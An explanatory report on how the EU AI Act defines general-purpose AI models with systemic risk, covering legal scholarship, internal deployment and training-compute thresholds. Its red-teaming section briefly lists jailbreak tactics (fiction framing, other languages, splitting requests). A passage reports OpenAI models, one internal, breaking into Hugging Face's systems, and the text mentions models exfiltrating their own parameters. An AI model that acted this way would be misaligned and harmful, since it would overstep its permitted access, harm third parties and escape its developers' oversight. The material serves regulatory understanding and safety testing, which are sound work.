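# General-purpose AI models with systemic risk: how regulation defines them and what red teaming can prove

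## What EU law means by a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning finished tools, and the duties depend on how a system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and, at the next level of risk down, high-risk uses such as exam scoring and CV-sorting software.

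Chapter V of the Act instead regulates the models that AI tools are built on, regardless of what anyone later builds with them. It places extra duties on developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These developers must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, commonly called red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm.

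### Models and systems

Article 3, the Act's list of definitions, defines "AI system" but not "AI model". The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July 2026, did not add the missing definition, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The problem extends beyond Europe. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes existing definitions of a model as "sparse, fragmented, and often purely derivative", which causes trouble when a law gives model developers and system developers different duties.

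Instead of a definition, the Act has a recital, one of the numbered explanations that come before the articles and help courts interpret them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Recital 97*, models are essential components of AI systems but become systems only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. In a chatbot, the model is the trained network that produces the words. The system also includes the website around it, the search tool it can call and the filter that blocks certain requests. This distinction matters because the Act's testing duty refers to the model, and someone who fails to get anything dangerous out of the chatbot may have learned more about the filter than about the model.

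EU law has no separate category for AI agents, which are programs in which a model uses tools to carry out a series of actions. The European Commission considers the existing definitions of systems and models sufficient to cover agents, so the rules on both apply.

### When a model counts as general-purpose

Under Article 3(63), a model is general-purpose if it displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies however the model reaches the market, whether as a free download or through a paid interface. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

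The definition doesn't set out how many tasks make a wide range, so a company can't use it to test a model. The Commission concluded that a list of tasks wouldn't solve this and chose a threshold for training computation instead. Under the indicative criterion in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, typically takes about this much computation when the training data are large.

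The criterion can include models that are not general-purpose and exclude models that are, and the guidelines allow for both errors. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the criterion because it outputs text, but it is not general-purpose if it only does transcription well. A chess model trained with the same amount of compute does not meet the criterion. In exceptional cases, a model below the compute threshold can still be general-purpose because it is competent at many things. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The guidelines do not bind anyone outside the Commission, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

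### Systemic risk and high-impact capabilities

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk more broadly than finance does, where the term usually means that one failure can bring down a whole system. Under the article, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the many products that other companies build on it.

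*Recital 110* gives examples of systemic risks, including lower barriers to making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with finding and exploiting software flaws, loss of human control, models that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias, and large-scale disinformation. The example closest to the financial meaning of systemic risk is a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. These risks call for very different tests. A chemist can judge whether a model's synthesis instructions would work, but nobody has an equally settled way to measure an effect on democratic processes.

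The definition depends on the term "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative. It specifies no particular level of skill in chemistry or hacking, and it rises whenever the leading developers release a more capable model. The European Commission accepts this and expects the level to change over time. A model that ranked among the best in the summer of 2025 might not meet the definition if its developer applied it again today. The word "recorded" also implies that someone has measured the leading models' capabilities.

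Legal scholars disagree about how these definitions fit together.

### The routes into the class

A developer must first determine whether its model is general-purpose. If it isn't, Chapter V does not apply, however much computation was used to train it. If it is, the developer must then determine whether it counts as a model with systemic risk under Article 51.

Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated copy, a general-purpose AI model is classed as having systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it has high-impact capabilities, which must be evaluated with appropriate technical tools and methodologies, "including indicators and benchmarks". The second, called designation, is that the Commission decides the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

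The law presumes that a model meets the first condition, having high-impact capabilities, if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. This presumption holds unless the provider shows otherwise. The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. Under Article 51, the European Commission can also change the threshold, or add benchmarks and indicators, by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, although the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page has described it as "currently under review".

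The legal test is a model's capabilities, and computation is only a shortcut for identifying them, but in practice classification depends mostly on computation. According to the 2025 guidelines, until the Commission adopts a delegated act, providers must notify it only if they cross the compute threshold, or a related threshold for companies that substantially modify another company's high-impact model.

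A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. That can be well before training ends, because companies plan their computing in advance. The provider may attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. The Commission wants evidence such as benchmark results, achieved or forecast. It does not accept the argument that safeguards make a powerful model harmless, because it treats safeguards as part of what providers of models with systemic risk must do anyway.

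The European Commission can also designate models that the threshold misses. The criteria, as the Commission summarises them, include the model's number of users, its scalability, its access to tools and evaluations of its capabilities. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts set up under the Act. It can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notification. If the Commission designated a model on the criteria above, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons.

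### What providers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties under *Article 53* (European Commission copy). Providers of models with systemic risk have four more under *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu copy).

| All general-purpose models (Article 53) | Additional duties for models with systemic risk (Article 55) |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results, for the authorities | Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, and document that testing |
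| Give information to companies that build the model into their own systems | Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources |
| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure |

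The duties in the left column are mostly about disclosure. A provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must document the results of its evaluations, but Article 53 does not specify which evaluations to run. Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to find out what the model can do. The difference matters most to open-source developers. If they publish a model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a free licence, and don't charge for the model, they are exempt from the first two duties on the left, unless the model is in the systemic-risk class.

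The duties on the right also continue after a model's launch. Providers must assess risk throughout the model's lifecycle, which the European Commission counts from the start of the large pre-training run, the main training run that gives the model its general abilities. The Commission treats later versions from the same provider as the same model as long as they descend from that run. A test report from the week before release therefore covers only part of the duty, particularly if the provider goes on training the model afterwards. The definition of "serious incident" is also broad, covering deaths and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious damage to property or the environment. The Commission adds serious security breaches, including the theft of a model's parameters and a model copying its own parameters out.

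### Red teaming

The term "red team" comes from military war games. During the Cold War, American planners had a red team play the Soviet side to find weaknesses in their plans. Computer security experts adopted the term for exercises in which an organisation hires them to break into its network using a real intruder's methods. AI developers borrowed it from computer security. In 2022, a group at DeepMind had one language model write provocative questions for another, and a group at Anthropic paid crowdworkers to try to get harmful answers from its models. Developers still use both automated and human red teaming.

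A tester red teaming a language model might ask for something the model should refuse and, after a refusal, try again by presenting the request as fiction, writing it in another language, or splitting it into steps that look harmless one at a time. A tester with deeper access might switch off the safeguards or retrain the model a little to see what it can do without them. The aim can be to find out whether the safeguards hold or how dangerous the model would be if they failed, and a report on red teaming should make clear which was the aim.

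A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for example several hundred virology questions with known answers. Anyone with access can run the same questions on two models and compare the scores, which makes benchmarks useful for deciding whether one model matches "the most advanced" ones. A red team, unlike a benchmark, changes its questions when the model gives an unexpected answer. This lets testers find failures nobody thought to list, but it also makes comparison hard, because the results depend heavily on the testers' skill, time and access.

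It also means that one successful attack proves the failure exists, whereas a month without one shows only that these testers, with this access and this much effort, did not find a way through. That result doesn't show whether a determined outsider would, which is what a regulator cares about. Both methods count as model evaluation under Article 55, which requires in a single sentence that providers use "standardised protocols" and test adversarially, although the two requirements conflict somewhat.

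### Supervision and dates

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, receives the incident reports and checks compliance. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that independent experts submitted to the Commission on 10 July 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk and has its own testing requirements. The Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Following the Code carries less legal weight than following a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written at the Commission's request, because only a harmonised standard gives a provider a legal presumption that it conforms. Providers that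 stay outside the Code must show that they comply by other adequate means.

Chapter V's duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could classify models from that date, but it could not fine anyone until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August.

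Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to both the European Commission's *General FAQ* and the amended Act. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change this deadline. In December 2026, a provider may therefore still be selling a model from July 2025 without having met all the duties, while the provider of a model released a month later has had to meet them from the day of release.

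The law thus leaves open which evidence puts a model in the class, such as its training compute, its benchmark scores or its number of users. It also leaves open which evidence shows that the provider has met its duties, when the central duty is to look for failures the provider may not have found.

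## How legal scholars read the definition

Article 51 sets out when a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk, and Article 3(65) defines systemic risk, but the Act doesn't explain how the two relate. If the definition adds a separate requirement, a regulator needs evidence of possible harm as well as capability. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that it does.

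In their paper for the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, they interpret the Act from its wording, purpose and structure, much as a court would. The paper contains no experiments. This method can show which interpretations the Act allows and where an interpretation fits the text poorly, but only the Court of Justice can decide between them.

### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

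Under Article 51(1), a model belongs to the class if it meets "any of the following conditions", the first of which is having high-impact capabilities. On the plain wording, meeting that condition is enough. Hacker and colleagues accept that the text seems to support this reading at first glance, but object that it would cover every model among the most advanced, including one that for some reason could do no large-scale harm. They therefore read the definition of systemic risk into Article 51, which makes high-impact capabilities necessary but not sufficient. The model must also pose a risk that is significant for health, safety, rights or society, specific to those capabilities, and able to spread along the value chain.

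The wording goes against Hacker and colleagues' view, and so do the European Commission's guidelines, which place a model in the class as soon as it meets either condition in Article 51. Article 52(2) supports their view better, because it lets a provider argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk even though it meets the requirement. That provision would be less useful if capabilities alone decided the classification. The Commission also concedes that models with high-impact capabilities only "typically" present systemic risks. But Hacker and colleagues' example of a capable but harmless model is one with near-perfect guardrails, and the Commission has ruled out that argument. Its guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed.

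In practice, a model with high-impact capabilities is classified as having systemic risk, and a lack of such risk can at most get it removed from the class. The two positions differ mainly over who must provide evidence. If systemic risk were a full condition of classification, a model whose dangers nobody had studied properly might not be classified. Under the Commission's approach, it stays classified until the provider makes a convincing case that it doesn't pose systemic risk.

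### What "specific to" means

The definition covers only risks that are "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues find three possible meanings for this phrase, and large-scale discrimination shows how much they differ. For example, thousands of employers might screen job applications with tools that rely on one model, and that model might mark down applicants with foreign-sounding names.

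"Specific" could refer to the category of risk, so that a kind of harm counts only if the most advanced models alone can cause it. Discrimination would fail this test, since older and smaller models discriminate too. Much of what the legislators evidently had in mind would also fail, because older models can give some help with cyber attacks or disinformation. This reading would make the definition of little use, since it would exclude most of the Act's own examples of systemic risk.

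"Specific to high-impact capabilities" could instead refer to the level of risk, which Article 3(2) of the Act defines as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. On this reading, a risk is specific to those capabilities if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones. The screening tool's bias would count if a frontier model made large-scale discrimination considerably more likely or more harmful. Even a high risk of discrimination would not count if it were about the same in old and new models.

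On the loosest reading, the risk must come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, whether or not other models have them too. Writing and assessing text is such a capability, so the screening tool's bias would easily qualify. Hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, would also qualify.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but they conclude that the reading based on the level of risk prevails. It fits both the Act's definition of risk and Recital 110, which describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities. The loosest reading fits badly with Article 51, which ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute. Finding out whether a model can write text doesn't require a benchmark of the leading models. The reading based on the level of risk seems the best interpretation of a clumsy phrase,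 though it makes the legal question depend on measurements that often don't exist.

Discrimination illustrates the difficulty. In the research that Hacker and colleagues cite, training on human feedback can reduce some explicit bias in larger models, but implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. They still conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, partly because people use the most advanced models for more purposes and trust them more.

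In a hypothetical example, an older model that treats 4 in 100 applicants unfairly and handles a million applications wrongs 40,000 people. A newer model that treats 3 in 100 unfairly but handles ten million applications wrongs 300,000, so it does more harm despite being fairer. But the extra harm comes from the volume of applications, and the definition requires a risk specific to capabilities. The argument works only if the newer model is used more widely because it is more capable, and employers may well choose a cheap, older model for a task like this.

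Hallucinations are even harder to fit into the definition because they tend to become less frequent as models improve. In 2024, Chelli and colleagues reported rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both now long out of date. Hacker and colleagues see only a narrow argument for including hallucinations, which is that a more advanced model may present its errors more convincingly and so lead more people to act on them.

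A red team that tests only the newest model can show that it will, for example, help plan a cyber attack. Under the level-of-risk reading, to show that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, someone must also run the same test on a less advanced model with the same effort and compare the results.

### The moving target

Because the standard is relative, a model can fall below it without changing. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem" because an older model may drop out of the class even though it is just as risky and people use it in the same ways. When progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models count as the most advanced.

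How often a model would drop out of the category depends on when the European Commission compares it with other models. The Commission does this at the time of notification, and its classification rules contain no routine procedure for removing a notified model just because competitors have overtaken it. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment and might cite other models' progress as its new reason. Otherwise, older models are more likely to drop out together, if the Commission raises the compute threshold, than one at a time.

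The relative standard matters more for newcomers. Suppose one company released a frontier model in the summer of 2025 and another releases an equally capable one in December 2026. The first company could hardly have denied that its model was among the most advanced, but the second can argue that its model is well behind, even though both models would give the same help to someone who wanted to misuse them. One defence of this result is that another model adds little danger when many equally capable ones are already available. That defence is weaker if the earlier models were available only through monitored services and the new one is free to download.

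### The Union market and the comparison with platforms

Systemic risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", an odd requirement for a definition that also mentions public health and fundamental rights. The requirement probably comes from the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which empowers the EU to harmonise rules for its internal market. If "market" means commerce, discrimination counts only when it has economic effects. Hacker and colleagues think it often does, since a biased hiring tool matches people to the wrong jobs and a biased credit model cuts people off from capital. An attack on someone's dignity with no economic effect would be harder to include.

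Some legal scholars prefer to read "Union market" as a market that law creates and limits. On this reading, fundamental rights are among the market's foundations, so serious damage to those rights is damage to the market. These scholars admit that the wording doesn't settle the question, because it seems to require separate proof of an effect on the market. In the longer run, they want legislators to delete the phrase.

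The EU had already regulated systemic risk without it. The Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms, also rests on Article 114, yet it doesn't require an effect on the market. It puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. They must assess four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content
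- harm to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being

The biased screening tool raises fewer questions of definition under the DSA if it belongs to a large enough platform, because nobody has to show that the discrimination is specific to the most advanced technology. A platform also stays in the class as long as it keeps its users, even if a rival builds a better platform. Hacker and colleagues therefore think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. But critics complain that the DSA's open-ended list leaves too much to political pressure and bargaining with platforms.

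Hacker and colleagues give less weight to a limit of this comparison. Counting users suits platforms because most of the harm they do depends on reaching a large audience. Capability is a better guide to risks such as a model helping to design a biological weapon, because one determined user could be enough to cause the harm. A developer could release such a model to only a few hundred customers, far fewer than 45 million.

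The AI Act and the DSA also overlap. A company that builds a model into a very large platform may already have to assess its risks under the DSA. Recital 118 of the AI Act then presumes that the company has met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues warn that this works only if the platform's assessment covers the model and the platform together. They cite Grok, the AI model on the social network X, which produced non-consensual sexual images in large numbers. Testing the model alone could show that it makes such images, but not how the network spreads them.

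### The case for a narrow class

Article 55 imposes expensive duties, and companies need to know whether those duties apply to them before they commit money to a training run. A definition that included every model capable of widespread harm would cover many developers, some of them small, and each would have to guess how a regulator saw its model. The AI Office also has limited staff, so if a handful of developers build the models most likely to cause very large harm, it makes sense to examine those models first.

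A more principled argument comes from *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes the dangers of a particular use, addressed by the Act's rules for high-risk systems, from those that come with a model's underlying capabilities before anyone has chosen a use. On that view, the Act's rules on AI in employment already cover the screening tool, and Chapter V can focus on what only the model's developer can find out.

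Hacker and colleagues agree that legislators may restrict Article 55 by training compute, benchmark results, release date or company size, in order to spare small firms, give a clear rule or focus enforcement. But they object to writing that restriction into the meaning of systemic risk, as if less advanced models could not cause it. They point to image models well behind the frontier that people have used to make fake nude pictures of real women.

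The definition of systemic risk helps determine which models are in the class. It also determines which risks their providers must assess, since Article 55 refers to "systemic risks". If Parliament adopted the proposed separation, the developer of the old image model might still have no extra duties, but the developer of a frontier model could no longer leave hallucinations out of its assessment by arguing that older models have them too.

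### Four specified risks and the place of fundamental rights

The drafters of the Code of Practice had to turn this definition into a list that a testing team could use. According to Hacker and colleagues, the drafters disagreed about whether to concentrate on extreme dangers to society or to give equal attention to harms, such as discrimination, that are more likely to affect vulnerable people now. The broader approach would have made providers' costs harder to predict.

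The result was a compromise. Appendix 1.1 of the Code names five types of risk, to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1.4 then specifies four systemic risks that every provider following the Code's Safety and Security chapter has to address:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control over the model
- cyber offence
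- harmful manipulation

The second list has no entry for fundamental rights and covers them only slightly, through manipulation. They can still be covered because Measure 2.1 of the Code requires providers to look for further systemic risks among all five types, and Appendix 1.3 lists discrimination and hallucination among the model tendencies to consider. But the provider has to decide that its own model's bias amounts to a systemic risk, and Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers will reliably do so.

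The imbalance follows in part from the Act's wording. If a risk is systemic only when it is significantly greater in the most advanced models, that is much easier to show for help with weapons or hacking than for bias, where the evidence is mixed. This explains why the code's drafters put the four risks first, but it doesn't justify leaving the assessment of other risks to chance. Article 3(65) lists fundamental rights alongside public health and public security without ranking them, and a voluntary code cannot change that. A provider with thorough red-team results for all four specified risks has answered only part of the legal question if it has never checked whether its model discriminates.

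### Models that never leave the developer

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Prompted by the incident, Andrš (2026) argued in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may apply to models that a company uses but never releases.

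At first sight, the Act does not cover general-purpose AI models that a company uses only internally. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and putting into service includes supplying a system for one's own use. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the July 2026 amendments left this wording in place. The definition's exclusion of pre-release research models supports the same reading.

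Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out how a model used only inside the company that developed it could still count as placed on the market. Staff usually use a model within a system that gives it tools, data and permissions, and a developer that runs such a system for its own purposes puts it into service. Under Recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service counts as having placed the model on the market as well. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls this rule a "legal fiction" and describes it for systems that a company sells, while Pistillo extends it to systems that a company only uses itself.

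Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be strange, because the Act would cover in-house systems built on weak models and exempt those built on the strongest. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* also gives the argument some support. It proposes that a system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface. On that definition, any model that an employee can type a question into is already part of a system.

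The first serious weakness is that a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it, a principle Pistillo relies on when discussing a different recital. The second is that putting a system into service for one's own use requires use in the Union, so a model that only engineers in California can access doesn't obviously qualify. Pistillo offers other arguments, including one based on systems whose output is used in the EU, but each adds another contestable step.

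The European Commission takes a position in between, counting internal use as placing on the market if the process is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Using a model to check every insurance claim would therefore count, but using one only to summarise staff meetings would not. The test is much less clear for a model that writes code for its own successor, which is the use that most worries safety researchers. The successor is a product, but whether the older model's help was "essential" is a matter of degree. A break-in that exposed Europeans' data might meet the criterion about people's rights, but by then it would be too late for a risk assessment.

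Developers might also invoke the Act's exemption for AI that they build and use solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo considers this exemption narrow, because Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately and a model that also helps the legal department has more than one purpose. Article 2(8) leaves a wider gap by excluding research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. Even Pistillo thinks that work before internal deployment arguably falls outside the Act.

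The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties that begin with pre-training last until a model is retired. That leaves open whether the Act covers a model that nobody outside the company can use. The Commission's lifecycle rule counts all of a provider's versions from one pre-training run as one model, so an unreleased research version arguably falls under the Act if it comes from the same run as a product on sale. This argument doesn't extend to a model from a separate run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that because the Act is product legislation, opinion remains unsettled on what the AI Office can do about a model its developer is still testing.

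The uncertainty is greatest while a developer is still deciding what to do with a model. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. A company that did the same today with a model it planned to sell in Europe would have to assess the risks throughout those months. Without such a plan, it could dispute the AI Office's right to see any of its test results.

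## Counting training compute

A developer knows roughly how much computation a model will take before there is a model to test. Benchmark scores and red-team reports come later and may be available only weeks before release. This timing is a large part of the case for the 10^25 FLOP threshold in Article 51.

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is the best available way to identify models that deserve regulators' attention. They start from scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) falls as training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and people also rely on them more, so their errors matter more.

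Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. Heim later co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. It reports that compute correlates weakly with performance averaged over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This is a problem for a law about systemic risk, because a model's average score reveals little about whether it can find a flaw in a bank's software.

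The stronger reasons for using compute are practical. Compute costs money, so a high threshold spares small companies without regulators having to define a small company. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 3.6×10^25 FLOP, and Anthropic's chief executive put the training cost at a few tens of millions of dollars. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute will generally end up with a weaker model.

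Outsiders can check training compute too, at least in principle. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and it can report this without revealing anything about the model's design. But Erben and colleagues point out that a regulator might need new laws, or the cloud companies' cooperation, to get those records. They add that the AI Office's authority to demand them under the Act is unclear. They list other checks, including protection for whistleblowers, a register of large computing clusters and a search for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute. For now the AI Office depends heavily on what providers tell it.

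Heim and Koessler accept that risk estimates and capability evaluations track danger better than training compute does. They reject both as a first test because they are slow and difficult to produce, and they reject user numbers because those don't exist until after release.

### Two ways to do the sum

A provider can count operations from the model's design. During training, a language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it makes a prediction (the forward pass) and then works out how to adjust its parameters (the backward pass). This takes about two operations per parameter going forward and four going back, which gives the approximation in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines:

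C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute C can be estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 7.5×10^22 FLOP, slightly below the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, has 405 billion parameters. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, almost four times the systemic-risk threshold. Solving the formula for training tokens gives about 15.6 trillion. Llama has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the Commission's small example but was trained on less than five times as many tokens.

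The approximation works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their providers have to count the operations actually performed.

The alternative is to count from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak they achieve. Another of the European Commission's examples is a one-billion-parameter model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, and the Commission assumes 50% utilisation. The product is about 6.6×10^23 FLOP, although the guidelines give 6.5×10^23. At 40% utilisation, the total would be 5.3×10^23. At 50%, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

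The two methods often give different results. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose requiring providers to report both figures and use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. Estimates of 8×10^24 and 1.12×10^25, for example, would give about 9.5×10^24, just under the threshold. The regulator could also treat a large gap between the two figures as a sign of a possible error or omission.

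The Commission didn't adopt this. Under its guidelines, a provider may use any method as long as, in its best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%, and it must document its assumptions. That tolerance is sensible for a figure that has to be ready before training begins, but it means that a model with a reported total above about 7.7×10^24 could actually exceed the 10^25 threshold.

### What goes into the total

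For the 10^23 criterion, a provider counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. The Act's 10^25 threshold applies to the "cumulative" amount, which the European Commission interprets, as a general rule, as all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The provider counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. The guidelines list which activities count and which do not, and the Commission expects the list to change.

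| Counts towards the 10^25 threshold | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and red teaming |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including data the provider then discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training the separate models whose weights the provider merges or builds on | Training a parent model for use in distillation |
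| | Training auxiliary models, such as reward models |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

Synthetic data is training data that an AI model generates. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10.

The same reasoning should apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. It isn't among the guidelines' examples, but its parameter updates clearly count, and the attempts are a kind of private synthetic data. Generating the attempts can take most of the compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11,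 so the updates were less than 0.2% of the total. A provider that applied the six-times formula only to the training examples would miss nearly all of the compute.

Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", leaves a larger gap. Suppose a company trains a teacher of one trillion parameters with 5×10^26 FLOP and keeps it in-house. Generating a trillion tokens of training text with the teacher takes 2×10^24 FLOP, at about two operations per parameter per token. Training a student with 50 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens takes another 3×10^24. The student's total is 5×10^24, half the threshold, even though much of its ability comes from a training run that used fifty times the threshold. Whether the Act covers the teacher is also disputed, because nobody outside the company uses it.

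For merged models, however, training compute overstates capability. If a provider combines the weights of two models, each trained separately with 6×10^24 FLOP, the merged model counts as 1.2×10^25 FLOP and the provider must notify the Commission, even though the model's capabilities will not have doubled.

The research exclusion leaves out the most compute. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. The Commission doesn't count such work if it improves a model only through what humans learn from it. The wording refers only to human learning, so it isn't clear how a provider should count experiments that an AI system runs and learns from on its own.

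Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training compute. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more compute, with 14% the most they knew of in a large model. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which would mean constant recounting. The argument that fine-tuning uses little compute soon became outdated. By 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, which Erben and colleagues admit they would probably not have expected a year earlier. They propose counting all compute that directly contributes to the final model's parameters, but letting providers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total.

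### When a provider must notify

The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is over the threshold, the provider has two weeks from then to notify the Commission. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations.

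A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting compute while the model is in development or use. If pre-training takes 8×10^24 FLOP and the provider later plans 3×10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the planned total exceeds the threshold, and the two-week notification period starts when the provider makes that plan. The two amounts are added together because the Commission treats all later versions from one pre-training run as the same model.

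The AI Office learns little from an early notification except that a large model is coming. Erben and colleagues think that one to three weeks before the final pre-training run, developers typically know whether the model will cross the compute threshold, but there is nothing to evaluate yet. They recommend that providers notify when they allocate chips to the run, send more detail when training ends and report again once the model is final. The Act instead relies on the continuing duties to assess and document risk for later information.

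A provider that contests its classification has a better chance if its model is only slightly over the compute threshold, because the European Commission considers how far the model exceeds it. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The duties can return, since the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if it learns that the original information was seriously incomplete or wrong.

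### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Many companies take another developer's model and train it further. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3×10^25 FLOP, more than most developers have used to train a model of their own.

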